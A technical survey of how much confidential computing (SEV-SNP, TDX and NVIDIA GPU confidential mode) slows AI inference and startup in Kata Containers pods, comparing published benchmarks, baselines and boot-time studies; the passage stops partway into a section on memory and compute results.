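# Performance overhead of AI inference in confidential Kata pods

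## What a confidential Kata pod is and what an overhead figure compares

A confidential Kata pod runs containers on a machine whose operator cannot read their memory. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs. Kubernetes, widely used software for running containers across a cluster of machines, schedules them in pods of one or more. The containers in an ordinary pod share the machine's operating-system kernel, so whoever controls that kernel can read everything they hold. Kata Containers, an open-source project, gives each pod a lightweight virtual machine (VM) with its own kernel. If the processor also encrypts the VM's memory and guards it against tampering, as AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX do, the VM is a confidential VM and the pod is a confidential Kata pod. A related project, Confidential Containers (CoCo), adds the features a tenant needs to rely on this setup, mainly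 attestation, a signed hardware report that lets a remote party check what software the VM is running.

An inference server, the program that answers requests to a language model, holds the users' prompts and the model's weights. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that an ordinary host has all of this in plaintext while the model runs. Protecting it slows inference somewhat. The measured slowdown depends heavily on the baseline, and published figures are measured against several different ones.

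### A request in an ordinary container

Suppose a user sends a prompt to a server running in a container on a machine with one GPU. The network card writes the packets into host memory by direct memory access (DMA), without the CPU's help. The host kernel passes them to the server process, which splits the text into tokens (word fragments) and copies these to the GPU. From then on the CPU mostly issues commands. A kernel submission is a command telling the GPU to run one function; "kernel" here means that function, not the operating system's kernel. A stripped-down 36-layer model that Asad and Grunseid wrote for testing needs about 181 submissions per step of text generation. A CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU functions, lets the CPU launch many of them with a single command.

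The GPU's work has two phases. In prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens together and stores intermediate results, called the KV cache. This is mostly large matrix multiplication, so its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU does arithmetic. In decode, the GPU generates the answer one token at a time. For each token, it reads the model's weights and the KV cache from GPU memory, does comparatively little arithmetic, and sends the new token to the CPU. Prefill accounts for most of the time to first token (TTFT), the delay before the answer begins. Decode determines the time per output token (TPOT), the average interval between later tokens.

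The distinction between prefill and decode matters because many of the slowdowns that protection causes are fixed delays. A one-millisecond delay is hard to notice in a prefill that lasts several hundred milliseconds, but it equals a fifth of a five-millisecond decode step. Servers reduce the effect by batching requests, so that one decode step produces a token for each of many users and the delay is spread across those tokens.

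### The same request in a Kata pod

A Kata pod has to start a VM before it can handle any requests. For GPU pods, according to the Kata Containers documentation, the Kata runtime first launches QEMU, which creates the VM with the GPU already attached. The guest kernel then boots from a minimal root filesystem. A small init program called NVRC loads the NVIDIA drivers, sets up the GPU, and starts the Kata agent, which creates the container.

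The prompt's packets reach the host as before, then cross a virtual network device into the guest, where a second kernel handles them again. Every memory access now needs two address translations, from the program's addresses to the guest's and from the guest's to the machine's physical addresses. Some operations also force an exit, in which the CPU stops running the guest and hands control to the hypervisor, the host software that manages VMs.

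The GPU path changes much less. With passthrough, the driver in the guest controls the physical GPU directly, so an ordinary kernel submission doesn't involve the host.

### What the confidential version adds

**SEV-SNP** is AMD's third generation of VM encryption. According to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), SEV encrypted each VM's memory with its own key, SEV-ES extended the protection to the CPU registers, and SEV-SNP added integrity protection. An engine in the memory controller encrypts and decrypts data as it moves between the processor and memory, and the hypervisor never has the key (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, *AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026). Integrity depends on the Reverse Map Table, which enforces a one-to-one match between real memory addresses and guest addresses, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* page. A host that tries to substitute a stale or relocated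 page therefore fails the check. For an inference server, the added overhead comes from encryption on each trip to main memory and from more elaborate exits to the hypervisor.

**TDX** is Intel's equivalent. The TDX module, a software component that the CPU verifies, sits between host and guest and keeps them isolated from each other. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page describes two consequences that can affect speed. First, the guest must formally accept its memory before using it, though firmware typically accepts the first 512 MB so that the kernel can start. Second, exits take more steps. In an ordinary VM, the hypervisor can read the guest's registers to work out which operation the guest attempted. TDX hides the registers, so the operation instead raises an exception inside the guest, whose kernel decodes it and makes a controlled call to the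 host.

Devices cannot read or write a confidential VM's private memory, so data usually passes through a bounce buffer, a region of memory that guest and host share. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for ordinary disk and network traffic. To send data, the guest kernel copies it into the buffer, and the hypervisor or device picks it up there. Incoming data lands in the buffer and the guest copies it out. Each operation takes at least two extra memory copies, according to the paper. Because the host can read the buffer, the guest has to encrypt anything sensitive before putting it there. Red Hat's 2026 overview of confidential containers therefore requires TLS, the encryption on web connections, to end inside the confidential VM. In the example above, the prompt stays encrypted until the server's VM decrypts it.

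**GPU confidential mode** extends the protection to NVIDIA GPUs from the Hopper generation (the H100) onward. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how the driver in the guest and the firmware on the GPU establish session keys, after which data crossing PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU, is encrypted and authenticated. The data passes through bounce buffers in shared memory, and the GPU decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) notes that the data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to compute on it. The arithmetic therefore runs at close to normal speed, and the overhead comes from transferring the prompt and output tokens and from submitting kernels. Each kernel submission took about 12 microseconds longer in Asad and Grunseid's single-GPU test.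 With several Blackwell GPUs, the mode also encrypts traffic over NVLink, the direct connection between them, but Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves that traffic unencrypted.

The NVIDIA driver manages these GPU bounce buffers itself, separately from the buffer the guest kernel uses for disks and network cards. When Asad and Grunseid traced the kernel's buffer, they saw activity only for disk and network traffic. A faster disk path would therefore not speed up the GPU path. A newer standard, TDISP, would remove the need for bounce buffers by letting devices access private memory directly, but both the CPU and the device must support it, and Sommer and colleagues describe it as not yet widely available.

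Attestation comes before inference. In the Kata GPU stack, an agent in the guest collects evidence about the CPU and GPU, a remote service checks it, and a key broker then releases secrets such as registry passwords or the key to an encrypted model. Attestation can also switch the GPU into the state in which it accepts work. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a 2026 benchmark post, describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no overhead to individual requests.

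### The ladder of baselines

These additions stack up in a fixed order, which gives four configurations to compare:

1. a container on bare metal, meaning directly on the host's kernel;
2. an ordinary VM, which adds the guest kernel, virtual devices and the extra address translation;
3. a confidential VM, which adds memory encryption, longer exits, and bounce buffers for disk and network;
4. a confidential VM with GPU confidential mode, which adds encrypted copies and commands.

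An operator moving from ordinary containers to confidential Kata pods would take on the overhead of both virtualization and confidential computing. Most GPU benchmarks use an ordinary VM as the baseline, so they leave out the overhead of virtualization.

Asad and Grunseid state that they compare two VMs on the same host with the same disks and GPUs. "On" means that the GPU is in confidential mode and the guest is a TDX confidential VM, so the comparison covers both changes at once. NVIDIA's benchmark has the same structure. *EnclaveX* (2026), which presents a system for running models inside attested confidential VMs, uses "native" for results from an ordinary VM with GPU confidential mode off, though a reader could easily take the word to mean bare metal.

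| Comparison | Workload | Starts from | Ends at | Includes container-to-VM step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | LLM serving and training, B200 GPUs | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM, GPU confidential mode | No |
| NVIDIA | LLM serving, B300 GPUs | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM, GPU confidential mode | No |
| *EnclaveX* | LLM serving, H200 GPU | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM, GPU confidential mode | No |
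| Sommer and colleagues | Disk traffic | Host | Confidential VM | Yes |

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured the overhead of the missing step for CPU-only inference. They ran Llama 2 models on one Intel server on bare metal, in an ordinary VM and in a TDX confidential VM. The ordinary VM added 1.82–5.38% overhead over bare metal, and the TDX VM added a further 3.02–7.01% over the ordinary VM. The total overhead was 5.51–10.68%. (The ends of the ranges don't combine exactly, presumably because they come from different settings.) The bare-metal baseline was a plain process, not a container, but a container also runs directly on the host kernel, so the difference should be small for this kind of work.

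In that test, plain virtualization added nearly as much overhead as encryption. Virtualization overhead is probably lower on a GPU server, where the weights sit in GPU memory and the extra address translation affects far less of the work. Chrapek and colleagues could not check this because they rented their H100 machines from a cloud provider and had no access to bare metal, so the GPU half of their study also uses a VM as its baseline.

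GPU confidential mode only works with a confidential VM, and the Kata documentation warns that its confidential GPU configuration for SEV-SNP will not run with the GPU's confidential mode off. Whole-pod tests of Kata GPU pods can therefore only measure the overhead of memory encryption and GPU encryption together, and separating the two overheads takes component tests. The missing comparison between an ordinary container and a plain Kata pod would be easier to make. Kata ships both confidential and non-confidential GPU configurations, so running the same server image in an ordinary container, a plain Kata pod and a confidential one on a single machine would show the overhead added at each step.

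### Carrying results from a VM over to a pod

None of the comparisons in the table used a Kata pod, but they are still informative because a confidential Kata pod is a confidential VM, with the same processor features, GPU passthrough and NVIDIA driver. The components Kata adds work mostly at startup. Once the container is running, the server's GPU commands go through the driver in the guest to the GPU, as in any other VM. NVIDIA's benchmark is more similar to a Kata pod than the other tests because it ran the server in a Docker container inside the VM, which is nearly the same layering.

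The throughput loss measured on a plain confidential VM is therefore a reasonable estimate for a pod that is already serving. It doesn't include the time the pod takes to start, and Asad and Grunseid exclude startup and attestation from their measurements. A running pod could also differ from the benchmarked VM in several ways.

Kata boots its own kernel and a minimal root filesystem, whereas the benchmarks used full Ubuntu guests with recent libraries. Asad and Grunseid traced the encryption of GPU copies to OpenSSL, a common cryptography library. NVIDIA's operations guide recommends OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer because it uses faster CPU instructions, so a pod with an older version would take longer over each copy. The kernel can also affect performance. In a bug report to Ubuntu, a user described slow RSA operations (used in setting up TLS connections) on SEV-SNP machines. The user reported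 that the guest lacked CPU instructions that were present when SEV-SNP was off, and saw no similar slowdown under Amazon Linux. This is a single report, but it shows that two guests on the same type of hardware can perform differently.

CPU placement is another. NVIDIA tells readers to pin virtual CPUs, which means tying each one to a particular physical core, but a pod gets pinning only if someone has configured the cluster for it. Poor placement would also slow an ordinary Kata pod, so it might not increase the relative overhead of confidentiality.

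An overhead figure depends on the memory page size of the baseline as well as the pod. Larger pages mean fewer address translations. Chrapek and colleagues found that TDX used 2 MB pages even though they had reserved 1 GB pages, which added 3.19–5.20% overhead in their two-socket CPU test. The same confidential VM therefore shows a higher overhead when compared with a VM that uses 1 GB pages than with one that uses 2 MB pages.

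A confidential Kata pod differs most clearly from a plain VM in how it handles container images. An ordinary node downloads an image once and keeps it on disk. A confidential pod downloads the image inside the guest, since the host must not be able to alter it, and Red Hat's version stores it in a filesystem in the guest's memory. The default VM has 2 GB of memory, which is too little for large images, and Red Hat's example raises it to 48 GB. Storing the image this way mainly affects startup and how much memory to reserve. It should have little effect on tokens per second, as long as the server still has enough memory.

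Some results are for several GPUs, which confidential Kata pods have supported for less time than a single GPU. NVIDIA's *Early Access* release for these pods supported only one GPU per pod, and only on SEV-SNP. The current Kata documentation also covers TDX and, on certain NVIDIA server models, multi-GPU passthrough.

### Adding up losses and converting between units

Losses at successive rungs multiply. If one step up the ladder loses a share *a* of throughput and the next loses a share *b* of what is left, the server keeps

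(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

of its original throughput. Two hypothetical losses of 3% leave 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.941, a total loss of 5.9%. With numbers this small, simple addition gives almost the same answer. The multiplication is exact when the same workload runs at every rung. When the figures come from different studies, it is only a rough guide.

A rough estimate can still be useful. Suppose an "on versus off" test reports a 3% loss, and the container-to-VM step it leaves out adds the slowdown that Chrapek and colleagues found on CPUs. The total loss would then be between 4.8% and 8.2%. The true figure for a GPU server is probably nearer the bottom of that range or below it, but an operator moving from ordinary containers shouldn't assume that it is 3%.

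Mixing units causes larger errors than mixing baselines. Some studies report added time and others report lost throughput, and the gap between the two percentages widens as overhead grows. If a step takes a fraction *t* longer, throughput falls by *t* / (1 + *t*). An extra 5% of time is a 4.8% loss of throughput, which is nearly the same, but an extra 50% is a 33% loss and an extra 100% is a 50% loss.

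In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the vLLM inference server handled eight requests at a time. When they switched protection on, throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second, and each decode step went from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. They report this as a 1.50× slowdown, which is correct for time, but throughput fell by 33%.

A third convention uses the confidential server as the baseline. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an H100 server that repeatedly swapped models in and out of GPU memory, and found throughput 45–70% higher without confidential mode. This means confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41% relative to the unprotected server, not 45–70%.

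## Startup experiments on confidential pods

An ordinary container starts in about a tenth of a second, while confidential pods running standard software have taken between about 2 and 17 seconds in published tests. Part of the gap comes from Kata itself. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) compared several platforms on an AMD server, starting each one 300 times and timing it from process creation to exit. Docker containers took around 100 milliseconds. Ordinary Kata containers took around 600 milliseconds because Kata has to boot a VM and then set up a container inside it.

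Confidentiality adds the rest of the startup overhead. Nearly all tests of its effect use small programs without a GPU, and several boot a confidential VM with no pod in it.

### The launch, step by step

When Kubernetes starts a pod, the kubelet, an agent that runs on each machine, passes the pod's specification to containerd, which manages the machine's containers. Containerd normally calls a runtime named runc to create the container's processes (Kulke, 2025, *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*). Kata's runtime creates a VM instead.

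A confidential pod on an AMD machine launches roughly as follows. *SEVeriFast* (Holmes, Waterman and Williams, 2024) describes the VM's part of the launch in detail.

1. QEMU starts, and the host sets aside memory for the VM. QEMU also asks AMD's security processor, a small low-power core on the same chip as the main CPU, to create the VM's encryption key.
2. The security processor hashes the VM's initial code and data and encrypts them with the new key. The hash becomes the launch measurement, which the tenant can check later. QEMU then closes this stage, and from that point the host cannot add anything to the measured contents.
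3. The VM starts running its firmware, usually OVMF, which gives a VM the same kind of startup environment as a physical PC. The firmware marks the guest's memory as valid and loads the guest kernel.
4. The kernel boots and starts the Kata agent.
5. Attestation follows. The guest gets a signed report that includes the launch measurement from the security processor, and exchanges it for the tenant's secrets.
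6. The guest downloads the container image, decrypts it if necessary with a key from step 5, and the Kata agent starts the container.

TDX follows much the same order, but the TDX module does the security processor's job, and it runs on the main CPU.

Step 2, which Holmes and colleagues call pre-encryption, takes a long time for the amount of data it handles because the security processor is slow. It took 257 milliseconds for the smallest version of OVMF, which is 1 MB, and 5.65 seconds for a stripped-down 23 MB Linux kernel. QEMU therefore supports a shortcut called measured direct boot, in which the security processor handles only the firmware and short hashes of the kernel, its command line and the initial files that the kernel unpacks into memory. The host passes the files themselves through shared memory. The guest copies them into encrypted memory, hashes them again on the main CPU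 and compares the results. If the host supplies a different kernel, the hashes don't match. If it also changes the hashes to match, the launch measurement changes and attestation fails.

Attestation took about 200 milliseconds in the same study, with the checking server on the same machine. Most of that time was probably spent on communication and checking, since producing the signed report on SEV-SNP took only about 6 milliseconds in *Wallet* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2026). A checking server in another data center would add network delay.

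Every confidential pod has to repeat step 6. Ordinary Kata pods on the same machine can share the host's copy of an image, but each confidential pod must download its own, according to the CoCo project's early release notes.

### Timing a single launch

Most of these experiments come from research on serverless computing, in which a cloud provider starts a small program, called a function, when a request arrives and shuts it down soon afterwards. *Serverless Functions Made Confidential and Efficient with Split Containers* (Shi, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that half of real-world functions run for less than a second, so a startup delay of several seconds can be much longer than the work.

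*Serverless confidential containers* (Segarra, Feldman-Fitzthum and colleagues, 2024) reports the slowest startup and is also the most complete test. It ran Knative, a serverless system for Kubernetes, on CoCo. One function took up to 17 seconds to start from an encrypted image with attestation, which covers all six steps above. The hardware was probably the original SEV. *Is OVMF too Slow for Serverless Confidential Computing?* (Feldman-Fitzthum, 2024) refers to two recent papers that had booted "SEV and SNP guests". One of them is *SEVeriFast*, which used SEV-SNP throughout. If the other is the Knative paper, which Feldman-Fitzthum co-wrote, then the Knative paper used SEV.

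Shi and colleagues timed only the VM part of a Kata launch and got much lower figures. A default confidential Kata VM took 6.3 seconds to launch on their AMD server, including about 4.9 seconds in the firmware. They then replaced QEMU and OVMF with Firecracker, a minimal program for running VMs, and a small piece of code that only verifies and loads the kernel. That cut the launch to 334 milliseconds. On an Intel server with TDX, the unmodified Kata VM took 1.8 seconds. The AMD figures are probably for SEV-SNP. The paper uses only the term "SEV", but their artifact appendix requires SEV-SNP and lists the same processor, an EPYC 7T83.

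In two further studies, researchers at the Technical University of Munich booted plain confidential VMs running full Linux systems. Sabanic and colleagues measured 8.3 seconds for an SEV-SNP VM and 3.7 seconds for an ordinary one. An ordinary Kata container took about 1.4 seconds on the same setup. That is more than twice the 2021 figure, which gives an idea of how much startup times vary between machines and software versions.

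Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024) timed each stage of the VM boot in *Confidential VMs Explained*. They used a fourth-generation AMD EPYC server and a fifth-generation Intel Xeon server, gave each VM eight virtual CPUs and 64 GB of memory, and took the median of ten runs. On the AMD server, they tested two versions of the SEV-SNP software, one based on Linux 6.8 and the other on Linux 6.9. The times are in seconds.

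| VM | QEMU and memory setup | Firmware | Guest kernel | Other system services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, AMD | 0.07 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 4.53 |
| SEV-SNP, Linux 6.8 | 1.28 | 3.80 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 9.19 |
| SEV-SNP, Linux 6.9 | 6.19 | 1.13 | 1.60 | 6.06 | 14.98 |
| Ordinary, Intel | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 3.21 |
| TDX | 1.86 | 1.05 | 7.59 | 5.35 | 15.86 |

A Kata pod would start in less time than these totals, because its guest uses a minimal root filesystem and skips most of the system services in the fifth column. Without that column, the newer SEV-SNP setup took 8.9 seconds and TDX took 10.5, while the ordinary VMs took 2.2 and 2.1, so confidentiality added roughly seven or eight seconds. That is still far more than the 1.8 seconds Shi and colleagues measured for the whole launch on TDX. The guest kernel is probably one reason, since Misono and colleagues used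 a general-purpose kernel and Kata's leaves out nearly everything a container doesn't need. Memory is another, because the host has to separate the guest's memory from its own before launch, and this takes longer for larger guests such as GPU servers.

Each of these studies measures a different interval. The Knative measurement continues through image decryption, Misono and colleagues stop when the system services have started, and Holmes and colleagues stop either when the kernel hands over to its first program or when attestation finishes. The 17-second and 334-millisecond figures are therefore not directly comparable. A study that reports only VM boot leaves out the time spent on the image, which may be the slowest step.

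### The dispute over firmware

Holmes and colleagues argued that the usual way of booting these VMs suits SEV-SNP poorly. On their EPYC 7313P server, OVMF ran for more than three seconds. Only a small part of that time went to checking the kernel and its initial files, which was the work the confidential VM needed. Most of the rest went to features that a short-lived VM never uses, such as drivers for emulated hardware.

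SEVeriFast replaces OVMF with a 13 KB boot verifier, a program that only sets up encrypted memory, checks the hashes and loads the kernel. Because it is so small, the security processor has much less to encrypt. SEVeriFast also compresses the kernel. MicroVMs, the very small VMs that serverless platforms use, normally use an uncompressed kernel to avoid spending time on decompression. But in a confidential VM every byte of the kernel has to be copied and hashed, so a smaller file saves more time than decompression takes. The operator also computes the reference hashes in advance, which removes up to 23 milliseconds from each launch.

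With an Ubuntu kernel, pre-encryption time fell from 288 to 8 milliseconds, and the firmware stage from 3.2 seconds to 33 milliseconds. Total startup time fell by 86% with the Ubuntu kernel, 89% with a smaller kernel that Amazon supplies for Firecracker, and 94% with the smallest kernel tested, although the paper's summary gives the range as 86–93%. The first two results include attestation, but the third doesn't because that kernel had no networking.

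These percentages compare one confidential VM with another. Even without attestation, SEVeriFast with the Amazon kernel took about four times as long to start as an ordinary Firecracker VM, which starts in about 40 milliseconds. The Linux kernel alone took 2.3 times as long to boot. Holmes and colleagues attribute this to the ownership check that SEV-SNP makes on memory writes and to slower exits to the host.

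Feldman-Fitzthum, an IBM engineer who helped found CoCo, replied at a developers' conference that OVMF "is not inherently slow" in a confidential VM. The talk traced much of the delay to particular configurations. For example, the firmware spent much longer connecting its consoles when the VM had a virtual random-number device, which Kata attaches to its VMs. The device itself was fast, but enabling it slowed the setup of the SCSI disk controller, during which the firmware saves settings to a flash chip that QEMU emulates. On SEV-SNP, each write to the emulated chip was slow. On the older SEV and SEV-ES, QEMU's flash failed to initialize, so the firmware happened to avoid the slow writes.

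When Feldman-Fitzthum repeated the test on a newer host kernel, the writes were no longer slow, perhaps because the kernel no longer allowed a type of read-only memory region for these VMs. Marking memory as valid still added some overhead, but less than expected. The talk recommended that Kata drop the random-number device and that QEMU warn users about invalid configurations. It also acknowledged that OVMF is complex and hard to analyze or optimize.

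The measurements by Misono and colleagues support the reply fairly well. With the Linux 6.8 software, the firmware took 2.9 seconds longer in an SEV-SNP VM than in an ordinary one. With the 6.9 software on the same server, it took only 0.2 seconds longer. They changed the versions of QEMU and OVMF along with the kernel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the flash fault, but it shows that the hardware never required a firmware delay of several seconds. If the QEMU baseline in the SEVeriFast tests had the same fault, the saving against current software would be smaller than 86%.

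Memory page size also affects startup time. Holmes and colleagues found that marking a 256 MB guest's memory as valid took over 60 milliseconds with small pages and less than one millisecond with large pages. Hashing speed may matter too. Sabanic and colleagues report up to 1.1 seconds to measure a 61 MB kernel, whereas the SEVeriFast boot verifier, which uses the CPU's special instructions for hashing, copied and checked a 15 MB kernel and its initial files in 33 milliseconds. Per megabyte, the verifier was many times faster.

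The firmware delay is therefore a poor guide to the permanent overhead of confidential pods. It is likely to depend on the version and configuration of QEMU, OVMF and the host kernel, so operators should measure it again after upgrades. In the table above, the newer AMD software shortened the firmware stage but took almost five seconds longer to set up memory.

### Many launches at once

Shi and colleagues launched 200 of their optimized AMD VMs at once, and the last one was ready after 28.5 seconds, an average of about 0.14 seconds per VM. A single VM launched alone took a third of a second. The server had 64-core processors, but the extra CPU cores didn't help because every launch needs the security processor, which has only one core and handles launch commands one after another. Total time therefore grows in proportion to the number of VMs.

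Holmes and colleagues saw the same pattern on SEV-SNP. The average boot time rose to about 1.8 seconds when 50 VMs started together, but stayed almost constant without SEV. They too suspected the single core, and suggested reducing its work by letting several VMs share an encryption key, though this would weaken the separation between the VMs. According to Shi and colleagues, TDX doesn't have this queue.

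In the Knative experiment, starting 16 functions at once took more than three minutes on CoCo, 20 times as long as on the ordinary version. Queuing for the security processor can explain only a little of that time. In the SEVeriFast tests, pre-encryption for a standard QEMU VM took about 0.29 seconds, so 16 VMs in a queue would need less than 5 seconds. Even if the launch commands took several times longer in the Knative setup, most of the three minutes would have to come from something else.

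Image handling is the most likely cause of the delay. Each of the sixteen confidential pods has to download and decrypt its own copy of an image, while ordinary pods on one machine can share a copy. This is an inference from how CoCo works and from the size of the delay. If it is right, a better way to deliver images would speed up startup on a CoCo cluster under load much more than faster firmware or a faster security processor would.

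Launch delays can also accumulate when incoming requests keep requiring new VMs. Sabanic and colleagues simulated half an hour of traffic from Microsoft's serverless platform, with 4,000 functions and 4.1 million requests. The median request waited 489 seconds when each function instance had its own confidential VM, compared with 5 milliseconds on their own system, which runs many functions inside each confidential VM. A hardware limit of about 500 confidential VMs per machine made the delays worse, because the machine couldn't keep enough VMs running to avoid new launches.

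### Keeping VMs ready

Serverless platforms usually avoid slow starts by keeping a pool of booted VMs waiting. For ordinary VMs this takes little memory, because VMs that run the same guest kernel can share one copy of its code in the host's memory.

Confidential VMs can't share memory pages because each VM encrypts its memory with its own key. The same kernel code looks different in every VM, so the host finds no identical pages to merge. A shared key wouldn't fix this on SEV-SNP. Holmes and colleagues note that the encryption also depends on the physical address, and that if the host moves one of a guest's pages, the guest's next access fails. Shi and colleagues found that 500 waiting microVMs needed 12.5 GB (25 MB each) without confidentiality and 42.5 GB (85 MB each) with it.

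Both of those figures are for very small guests. Sabanic and colleagues measured about 168 GB of memory for 500 functions in full confidential VMs, or roughly 340 MB each. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*, put the memory overhead of a CoCo pod on TDX at about 2 GB, which would limit a 64 GB machine to about 30 pods. Their estimate deserves some caution because they are presenting a competing design. Also, 2 GB is the default size of a Kata VM, so the figure may reflect how much memory Kata reserves more than how much the guest uses. They also describe their TDX servers as Ice Lake machines, a generation older than the first Intel processors with TDX.

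Saving a booted VM to disk and restoring it later would avoid both the boot and the memory held by VMs kept waiting. Ordinary serverless platforms do this, but SEV-SNP and TDX did not support it when Shi and colleagues wrote their paper. They expected restoring a VM to be slow even with support, because the processor would have to measure and encrypt the restored memory again.

Several groups have instead put many workloads into one confidential VM that is already running. CoFunc, built by Shi and colleagues, prepares a new container in under 15 milliseconds this way. The system in *Wallet* takes 12.4 seconds to set up its VM, after which a function can start in about 10 milliseconds if its runtime is already loaded. But software inside the VM must then isolate the workloads from each other, whereas Kata uses the processor to do this. CoFunc also lacks GPU support, which Shi and colleagues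 leave to future work.

### From short functions to model servers

A 17-second start is far too long for a function that runs for one second, but it is only 0.02% of the day for a model server that runs all day. Even a server that restarted every hour would lose only about 0.5% of its time. The startup figures in this section should therefore not be added to a throughput loss. They matter when an operator needs another server quickly because traffic has jumped or a machine has failed.

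Some of the small-VM results should carry over to that situation. Pre-encryption time depends on the size of the firmware, which doesn't grow with the model, and the CPU's part of attestation shouldn't change much either. Together these took about half a second in the QEMU setup that Holmes and colleagues tested. The firmware stage adds one to five seconds, depending on the software.

The queue at the security processor should matter much less for GPU servers than for functions. A machine with eight GPUs can start at most eight pods with one GPU each. Pre-encryption takes 0.29 seconds per VM, so the last pod would wait a little over two seconds.

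SEVeriFast's speedup is harder to transfer to Kata's GPU pods. It depends on Firecracker, which supports only a few simple virtual devices, whereas these pods use QEMU with the physical GPU attached. SEVeriFast's test VMs had one virtual CPU and 256 MB of memory. A smaller boot program could still work in QEMU, but someone would have to build it and test it with GPUs.

Functions are also poor stand-ins for inference servers in the later stages of startup. Their images are small, while an inference server's image is often several gigabytes. A 10 GB image takes at least 8 seconds to download over a 10-gigabit connection. Eight ordinary pods on one machine could share that download, but eight confidential pods would each need their own, which would take more than a minute in total on the same connection. A GPU pod must also load the NVIDIA drivers, attest the GPU and read the model's weights,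 and the serverless tests include none of these steps. Even for functions, loading the application can take longer than booting the VM. In CoFunc, loading a face-detection program with its 200 MB image-processing library took 895 milliseconds on the AMD server when the library wasn't already in memory, well over twice as long as booting an optimized VM.

Each waiting pod also occupies a GPU that could be serving requests, because Kata attaches the GPU when it creates the VM. This matters far more than a few hundred megabytes of unshared memory. An ordinary server that waits with its model loaded ties up a GPU too, but confidential pods take longer to start, which gives operators more reason to keep a pool of them waiting.

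## Tests of memory encryption and CPU-only inference

Once a confidential VM is running, inference on its CPUs has usually been 3–7% slower than in an ordinary VM. The slowdown reached 16–18% in one test where dozens of threads kept stopping to wait for each other. Slowdowns tended to be smaller when the server processed larger batches. None of the inference tests used a Kata pod, and nearly all ran without a GPU. On a GPU server, encrypting main memory slows only the supporting work, such as splitting text into tokens and scheduling requests.

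### Where a running guest loses time

Memory encryption slows only accesses to main memory, so a program that fits in the processor's caches runs at nearly full speed. A language model running on a CPU doesn't fit in the caches, so each decode step reads all the weights from main memory. Misono and colleagues found that a random read from memory took 16 nanoseconds longer in a confidential VM, on both AMD and Intel.

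Ownership checks add further overhead. On SEV-SNP, the memory controller looks up each page's owner in the Reverse Map Table and stores the result in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent address translations. TDX records page ownership in its own table, which takes up about 0.4% of the host's memory, according to Shutemov (2026) in *x86/virt/tdx*. The host must reserve this memory, roughly 4 GB on a 1 TB machine, even if it never runs a confidential VM.

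The first use of any memory is slow because the guest must accept each page. Misono and colleagues timed a program that claimed 32 GB. Its first run took 28.1 seconds under SEV-SNP, against 17.6 in an ordinary VM on the same server. Under TDX it took 29.1 seconds, against 15.2. The extra time was 0.33 to 0.43 seconds per gigabyte. By the second run the guest had already accepted the pages, and the difference fell below 5%. A server that loads its model once and keeps it in memory incurs this delay only once, so it has little effect on tokens per second.

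Exits to the host continue for as long as the guest runs. A simple call to the hypervisor took 1.1 microseconds in an ordinary VM on the AMD server and 3.9 under SEV-SNP. On the Intel server, the time rose from 1.8 to 12.1 microseconds under TDX, probably because every switch goes through the TDX module. Pure computation rarely causes exits, but a virtual CPU with nothing to do executes a halt instruction that hands control to the host, and the host has to wake it when work arrives.

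### Page size and processor sockets

The TLB holds translations for a limited number of pages. A model with 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers takes about 14 GB, which is 3.4 million pages of 4 KB or about 6,700 pages of 2 MB. With the smaller pages, the processor often fails to find a translation in the TLB and has to search both the guest's and the host's page tables. On SEV-SNP, it must also check page ownership again.

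Under TDX, the available page size depends on the host kernel. Chrapek and colleagues saw 2 MB pages on their servers. But in January 2026, Zhao was still proposing to add 2 MB pages for private TDX memory to the main Linux kernel through the patch series *KVM*. The patches build on separate work, outlined in *guest_memfd HugeTLB overview* (2026), on the kernel component that supplies private guest memory.

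Even with these patches, some memory would stay in small pages. If a guest accepts a region in 4 KB pieces, the host has to map it in 4 KB pages and doesn't merge them later. The same happens when a guest shares part of a 2 MB page with the host and then takes it back. A TDX pod limited to 4 KB pages would probably slow down more than the VMs that Chrapek and colleagues tested, though they didn't measure that case.

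On servers with two processor sockets, each with its own memory, a core reads the other socket's memory more slowly than its own. On the Intel servers in this study, the link between sockets also encrypts the traffic. Hypervisors normally avoid these slower reads by keeping a VM's memory on the same socket as its CPUs, but Chrapek and colleagues found that the TDX driver ignored the placement they had requested.

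Running a model across both sockets instead of one raised the total overhead of TDX over bare metal from 6–11% to 12–24%. Much of the increase came from virtualization and page size. Compared with an ordinary VM that also used 2 MB pages, TDX still added only 4–10%. Sub-NUMA clustering, a processor setting that divides each socket's memory into smaller regions, raised the overhead in test runs from about 5% to 42%, and it was turned off for the rest of the study.

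An operator can avoid most of this by fitting the pod into one socket, but that isn't always possible. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was too large for one socket's memory on the test server.

### Memory and compute results

Misono and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests, on a server with a 96-core AMD EPYC 9654P and another with two 56-core Intel Xeon Platinum 8570 processors. Their baseline was an ordinary VM on the same machine with memory encryption off. They pinned virtual CPUs to physical cores, and no VM needed more cores than one socket has, so the placement problem should have had little effect.

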